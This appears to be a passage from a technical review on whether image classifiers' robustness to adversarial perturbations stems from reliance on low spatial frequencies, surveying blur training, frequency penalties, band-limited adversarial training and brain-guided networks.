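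The same study reports that attacked and clean images differ mostly at middle and high frequencies, even for adversarially trained networks. This is compatible with the first result because the comparison divides the attacked image's amplitude by the clean image's. Photographs have little high-frequency energy, so a small change there gives a large ratio.

In 2026, Huang and colleagues compared the gradients of two networks that were both adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with a million generated images. They also trained the second network to match the image generator's internal features, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.4% to 64.1%. Its gradient was smaller overall, with the largest reduction at low frequencies, where the sensitivity was concentrated. Matching the features of a classifier trained on noisy images instead raised sensitivity to middle and high frequencies and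 lowered robustness. So once a network is robust, further gains can come from reducing its sensitivity to low frequencies, and shifting its sensitivity further towards them is not necessarily an improvement.

*FastDINOv2* (2025) trained DINOv2, which learns without labels, by introducing frequencies in stages. The resulting model's heat map showed far fewer errors than the original's at low-to-middle frequencies but more at middle-to-high ones, roughly the reverse of the trade-off in the noise-augmented networks.

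The cortex-matched networks of Shao and colleagues had no adversarial training. Attacks on the more robust ones had a smaller share of their energy in the top octave (rank correlation −0.81). Robustness correlated positively with the share below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87) and most strongly with the share between 28 and 56 cycles (0.98). But it correlated negatively with the share between 7 and 14 cycles (−0.67), so even within this group, robustness did not simply increase as the energy moved to lower frequencies.

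Huang and colleagues also found a network that was not robust but had a frequency profile like that of a robust one. They trained a simple classifier on the internal features of a frozen image generator, without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations against this classifier had little high-frequency energy, much like those against an adversarially trained network. The classifier resisted very small perturbations better than a standard network did, but it needed adversarial training to reach competitive robustness.

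## Changing frequency reliance to see whether robustness follows

Adversarial training changes a network in many ways at once, so it can't show whether the shift in frequency sensitivity causes the robustness or merely comes with it. Comparing trained networks has the same weakness. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* presented small striped patches to the units of robust and ordinary networks, and found that the robust networks' units preferred frequencies more like those preferred by neurons in macaque primary visual cortex (V1). Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, compared 17 CIFAR-10 networks and found that it took larger perturbations to fool the networks whose adversarial perturbations were lower in frequency. Seven of the 17 had adversarial training,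 which could have produced both the low frequencies and the robustness.

To test whether frequency reliance causes adversarial sensitivity, researchers have to change a network's frequency reliance, keep the rest of its training the same, and then run a strong attack that can use every frequency. They also have to measure the reliance again afterward, because an experiment that failed to change it isn't evidence against the claim. Few published experiments do all of this.

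### Penalising dependence on one band

Bernhard and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that compares the network's class scores f for a picture x with its scores for filtered copies of the same picture:

L + λ₁ · ‖f(x) − f(x_low)‖² + λ₂ · ‖f(x) − f(x_high)‖²

L is the ordinary loss. With only the first penalty, the network has to give nearly the same scores with or without the fine detail, while with only the second it has to classify images without the coarse content. They tried several cutoffs and attacked each network with PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. The table gives the highest accuracy under attack across cutoffs.

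| Dataset | One penalty, low or high | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Ten-class ImageNet subset | 0% | 36% |

The low-frequency penalty worked only on SVHN, whose pictures hold most of their useful information at low frequencies. Even there, the result depended on the cutoff. Keeping frequencies up to six cycles gave 41% accuracy under attack, while keeping them up to ten gave none. Bernhard and colleagues suspected that high frequencies were spoiling the result on CIFAR-10, so they also trained networks with the penalty on low-pass filtered pictures. The best of these kept 11%, about the same as guessing.

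The 36% on the ImageNet subset came from a network trained with a penalty for giving different class scores from the frequencies up to 40 cycles and from those above 20. This penalty makes a network use both low and high frequencies, whereas the popular explanation implies that it should stop using the high ones. The figure needs checking with AutoAttack, because a penalty that evens out the class scores can also flatten the gradients that PGD follows. The paper also doesn't check whether the penalty changed which frequencies the network relies on, since its heat maps cover networks trained on filtered images but not those trained with the penalty.

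Combined with adversarial training, the penalties raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 55% to as much as 61%, though the 61% network lost four points of clean accuracy. The high-frequency penalty alone reached 60% with no loss of clean accuracy, and the best low-frequency penalty also reached 60% but lost five points. On SVHN, using both penalties raised accuracy under attack from 54% to 66% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. If relying on low frequencies were the source of robustness, the high-frequency penalty should have made the networks less robust. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that adversarial training had already pushed the networks towards low frequencies, which changes the effect of a further constraint.

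A more recent version of the idea has not been tested against adversarial attacks. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the first three convolutions of a ResNet-18 with layers that process each input twice, once unchanged and once after a Gaussian low-pass filter. The training loss penalises differences between the two results. On CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy over 19 kinds of corruption rose from 68.33% to 68.60%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.82% to 84.23%.

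A gain of 0.27 points could be due to chance in a single training run, and the paper doesn't report the variation between runs. Accuracy rose by about two points under blur and fell by about two under noise. Almost all of the fall came from impulse noise, where accuracy dropped from 53.4% to 45.9%. Noise mostly corrupts high frequencies, so a network that had stopped using fine detail should have tolerated it better. Despite the paper's title, Ranabhat and colleagues didn't measure shape bias, which they leave to future work.

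### Adversarial training inside one band

Maiya and colleagues changed the perturbations used in adversarial training rather than the images. Besides the 64 single-frequency networks described earlier, they trained four networks, each against attacks confined to a different band of the block DCT.

Each network was most robust in the band it had trained on. Training against middle- or high-frequency attacks also protected a network over a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while training against low-frequency attacks protected it over a narrower range. The sign step of the L∞ attack moves some energy between bands, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because it widens the range of training frequencies at both ends. Taking the sign of the finest horizontal wave in a block moves about 18% of its energy to coarser waves, and taking the sign of the coarsest non-constant wave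 moves the same share to finer waves.

Other experiments divided the perturbation unevenly between bands. In one, a weight λ set how much of each attack step went to the lower half of the frequencies:

step = λ · α · sign(g_low) + (1 − λ) · α · sign(g_high)

Here g_low and g_high are the parts of the gradient in the two halves, and α is the step size. The researchers trained ten networks per dataset with different values of λ. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, more weight on low frequencies made the networks more robust but less accurate on clean images. At λ = 0.9, robustness on ImageNet fell steeply, which they attribute to neglect of the frequencies just above the middle. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then dropped sharply, because high frequencies matter more there.

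In a related test with four bands, giving the low bands more of the perturbation budget produced results closest to ordinary adversarial training. Giving the high bands more produced better clean accuracy on every dataset except CIFAR-10. The printed shares are a quarter, a third, a half and all of the budget, which add up to about twice the budget, so these networks may have trained on larger perturbations than usual. Maiya and colleagues conclude that a network needs adversarial training only at the frequencies that matter most for its dataset.

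These experiments show where a network needs protection. They don't test whether relying less on fine detail makes a network more robust, because the researchers trained the networks against attacks instead. The ImageNet results still count against the popular explanation. If fine detail were the main weakness there, training against fine perturbations should have helped most.

### Blurring what the network sees

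Blur is the most direct way to make fine detail less useful. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a fixed Gaussian blur (σ = 1.5 pixels) applied to its input. They chose that width because it kept clean accuracy around 90%, similar to other robust networks. The blur remains at test time, and the attacker can compute gradients through it.

They measured robustness as the smallest perturbation that made the classifier predict a particular wrong class, chosen at random for each picture. To find it, they ran PGD and a gradient-based boundary attack several times and kept the smallest successful perturbation. This guards against one attack failing, but an attacker who accepts any wrong class would usually need a smaller perturbation. They report that blurring improved robustness to both adversarial attacks and common corruptions. On corrupted pictures, accuracy was highest at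 a moderate blur and fell when the blur was weaker or stronger.

Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, blurred only the training pictures. They reasoned that much of what people see is blurred, at the edge of vision or out of focus, while ImageNet photographs are nearly all sharp. They trained eight convolutional architectures on greyscale ImageNet pictures in three ways. One set trained on only sharp pictures. The weak-blur set trained on sharp pictures 69% of the time and slightly blurred ones otherwise, in proportions based on measurements of people's eye movements. The strong-blur set trained on pictures with blur levels of σ = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels equally often.

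They checked the effect on the networks by finding which gratings each unit responded to most. Strong blur shifted the units' preferences to the lowest frequencies and weak blur to intermediate ones. In most networks, the units also responded to a wider range of frequencies. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* similarly found that a network trained on both blurred and sharp pictures recognised objects over a broader range of frequency bands. Blur training may therefore do more to make networks use coarse cues than to stop them using fine ones.

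The strong-blur networks classified more than 60% of cue-conflict images by shape, and they resisted most kinds of noise and blur better than the standard networks. Their gains against PGD were smaller. At an L∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, average accuracy was 19.6% with strong blur and 13.6% with sharp images only. At an L2 budget of 1, it was 12.0% with strong blur, 7.1% with weak blur and 4.5% without blur. This ordering is consistent with a causal effect of blur, but the strong-blur networks still misclassified about 80% of attacked images at the L∞ budget, which is far below the usual 4/255.

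### Networks trained to match the visual cortex

Another line of work trains networks to represent images as the visual cortex does. If people are hard to fool, this might make the networks harder to fool too. Li and colleagues studied two such networks, both using greyscale images. One was a ResNet-18 trained so that images that produced similar activity in mouse V1 also produced similar features in the network. The other was a VGG-19 trained both to classify images and to predict the responses of neurons in monkey V1.

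The table compares each with an ordinary network. The half-power frequency, in cycles per pixel, is the frequency below which half of a perturbation's energy lies.

| Network | Average smallest perturbation | Half-power frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.34/255 | 0.442 |
| Guided by mouse V1 | 3.09/255 | 0.316 |
| Ordinary VGG-19, TinyImageNet | 1.93/255 | 0.316 |
| Guided by monkey V1 | 2.64/255 | 0.306 |

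Guiding the network with mouse data made it more than twice as hard to fool, and the half-power frequency of its perturbations fell from slightly above the flat-spectrum value of about 0.40 to well below it. Li and colleagues took this to suggest that a low-frequency preference inherited from the brain explains the robustness. The network guided by monkey data also became about a third harder to fool, but the half-power frequency of its perturbations hardly changed. They acknowledged the difference and suggested that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that aren't low-frequency.

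They also offer a reason for the difference between the animals. Mouse V1 neurons prefer about 0.04 cycles per degree, and the mice saw pictures 67.5 degrees high, so the preferred frequency was 2.7 cycles per image. The same calculation for the monkeys gives 16.3 cycles per image. This is consistent with each network inheriting its animal's preference, but the evidence comes from two networks that also differ in design, dataset and training method.

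*Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024) used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large set of brain scans of people looking at photographs. Each network was a ResNet-18 with two outputs, one that classified the picture and one trained to reproduce a single brain region's response to it. Because no one had scanned people viewing all the training pictures, separate models predicted the responses used as targets.

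Shao and colleagues' May 2026 preprint starts from seven of these networks, each guided by a different region along the brain's object-recognition pathway, from V1 to the temporal-occipital region (TO). The later the region, the harder the network was to fool. Four controls did worse: an unguided network, one guided by random noise, and two guided by real V1 or TO responses assigned to the wrong pictures. The gain therefore seems to depend on the content of the brain responses, not merely on having a second task.

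Robustness here means the area under the curve of accuracy against L∞ budget, for PGD attacks with budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. The researchers trained each kind of network five times from different random starting points. The perturbation spectra described earlier include only successful perturbations from attacks at 4/255, about 1,900 per network.

Across the ten guided networks, the robustness gain rose with the share of energy in the human channel, from 28 to 56 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.98), and with the share below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87). These correlations aren't independent, because the shares add up to 100%, so a network with less energy in the top octave must have more elsewhere. Other properties that change steadily from V1 to TO could also produce these correlations.

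### Moving the reliance on purpose

Shao and colleagues then tried to create the same preferences without any brain data. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 50 ImageNet classes and altered some of the training pictures by phase scrambling. In the altered pictures, each wave kept its strength, but outside a chosen band the researchers replaced its phase with a random one:

new phase = angle of [ M · e^(iφ) + (1 − M) · e^(iφ_r) ]

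Here φ is the original phase, φ_r is a random phase, and M is a mask that is 1 where the phase should be kept and 0 where it should be randomized. Inside the band, the network could still learn from edges and shapes. Outside it, the waves kept their natural strength but had random positions, which should teach the network to ignore them. The researchers did not alter any test images.

They reasoned that if the human channel caused the robustness, preserving it alone should help most, and a gentle low-pass mask that keeps part of it should help somewhat. If low frequencies were the cause, preserving only the human channel should help little. In most conditions they altered 30% of the images to create a weak bias and 50% to create a strong one.

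| Content left intact in the altered pictures | Robustness compared with unaltered training |
|---|---|
| Human channel only | Clearly lower, and lower still with the strong bias |
| Below 3.5 cycles only | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low-pass mask from a blur of σ = 1.5 | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low-pass masks from a mixture of blurs | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some pictures, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
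| Everything except the human channel | Lower |
| Everything except below 3.5 cycles | Lower by a larger amount |

They attacked the new networks and measured the spectra again. The share of energy had risen in the intended bands, including the human channel, so a failed manipulation doesn't explain the drop in robustness. Scrambling the human channel did less harm than scrambling the lowest frequencies, so robustness didn't depend on that channel more than on other bands.

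The formula for the human-channel mask leaves some doubt about where the mask is centred. The paper gives the centre as 4.5 octaves, the value from the original human experiment, which counted octaves from 1.75 cycles per image. That puts the centre at 39.6 cycles per image, but the formula, read literally, counts from 1 cycle and would put it at 22.6. Energy rose in the intended octave, which suggests that the researchers used the right position, and readers can check this in the public code.

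The combined condition is also limited because each altered picture kept either the human channel or the lowest frequencies, never both. The network therefore never learned from altered pictures in which the two bands fitted together, whereas the cortex-guided networks learned from whole photographs. Even so, the combined networks ended up with more energy in both bands, as the guided ones had, and they were less robust than the unguided baseline.

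### Large shifts with small gains

The low-frequency networks gained a little robustness, so Shao and colleagues asked whether that gain could explain the effect of brain guidance. Unlike the guided networks, the first set of low-frequency networks had not started from pretrained weights, so the team trained another set with the same recipe as the guided ones. For the network that kept only frequencies below 3.5 cycles, they raised the proportion of altered images to 80% to overcome the biases of the pretrained weights.

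That network's reliance shifted about twice as far as the guided networks' did, but it was no more robust than any of the seven. The network trained with the mixture of low-pass masks shifted up to four times as far, but was about as robust as the network guided by the lateral occipital region (LO), which had barely shifted towards low frequencies.

The paper calls the low-frequency gains modest, but matching the LO network is a reasonable result, because LO lies late in the brain's recognition pathway. The stronger evidence is that networks reached similar robustness with very different shifts in reliance. This argument assumes that a larger shift should bring a larger gain, which may be wrong. Too large a shift could reduce accuracy and cancel some of the benefit, much as Li and colleagues saw when they blurred too heavily. Networks with shifts as small as LO's, produced by mild scrambling,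 would be a closer comparison.

Shao and colleagues also compared the networks' internal representations with brain activity. For 1,000 pictures, they calculated how much each pair differed in a network's last features and in one participant's brain scans, then correlated the two sets of differences. Most frequency-biased networks resembled V1, V4 (a region midway along the pathway) and TO no more than the unbiased baseline did. The strong mixture network resembled V1 and V4 slightly more, but still far less than the guided networks did, partly because the guided networks had trained on brain responses.

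From this they propose that the guided networks are robust because of how the networks arrange pictures internally. In this account, the brain transforms its input until all views of one object form a compact group that a simple boundary can separate from other objects. Features that are stable across views, such as coarse shape, then gain weight, while unstable fine texture loses weight. The change in frequency reliance would be a by-product. They cite their earlier findings that guided networks form more compact and separable categories, and that training a network to copy only the coarse arrangement qualitatively reproduces the robustness gain. The 2026 experiments are consistent with this account but don't test it, because they vary frequency and not arrangement.

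### How far the result extends

The study is the most complete intervention so far, with a measured change in reliance, a range of attack budgets and repeated runs. But it is a single preprint that tested one network design, ResNet-18, on 50 classes. It used only PGD attacks, and AutoAttack might change some of the small differences. The robustness score also depends on clean accuracy, so a network that becomes less accurate on clean pictures will score lower at every budget. Part of the harm from the human-channel bias could come from this lost accuracy, since scrambling everything outside that channel destroys the coarse layout, where photographs have most of their energy.

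The researchers also inferred reliance from the spectra of successful attacks, which may not match the frequencies the network uses to classify clean pictures. Each guided network's spectra came from a single training run. Measuring accuracy on band-pass-filtered clean pictures would give independent evidence of reliance.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that they imposed the bias only through the training images. In the brain, individual neurons prefer different frequencies, and the structure of the visual system may fix those preferences. A network whose units had built-in preferences might behave differently. But building the filter into the network creates another problem, because it changes the gradients that both training and the attacker use. Anti-aliased pooling has the same problem, since it also changes the network's structure.

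The new result conflicts less with the earlier blur studies than it first seems to. Shao and colleagues saw no gain in robustness when they trained on filtered pictures instead of phase-scrambled ones, whereas Jang and Tong had found one. Filtering also shifted frequency reliance less precisely than phase scrambling did. The human-channel filter shifted it only slightly, and the filter for the lowest frequencies raised it most in octaves outside its target. Shao and colleagues suggest that filtering removes cues without teaching the network to ignore them, so the network still uses fine detail whenever it is present.

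The budgets also differ. Jang and Tong measured their L∞ gain at about 0.26/255, just over a quarter of the new study's smallest budget. A six-point advantage at the smaller budget could easily vanish at the larger one. Li and colleagues used a different intervention, keeping their blur in front of the network during the attack. The effect of their blur width, 1.5 pixels, also depends on image size. A blur that wide halves the strength of waves at 4 cycles per image on a 32-pixel picture, but at 28 cycles per image on a 224-pixel picture. The σ = 1.5 condition in the 2026 study therefore kept much more detail than the CIFAR-10 network it was modelled on.

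Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, tested an edge-preserving bilateral filter applied during both training and testing. Under an L∞ attack of about 8/255, the filter raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 0.2% to 1.0%. Adding random noise to the input instead gave 25.5%, and noise followed by the filter gave 36.5%. Random noise makes gradients unreliable, so an attack that averages over the noise is a fairer test. Under that attack, accuracy was 1.2% with the filter alone, 12.0% with noise alone and 18.9% with both. The filter helped when combined with noise, but removing fine texture by itself left the network almost as easy to fool as before.
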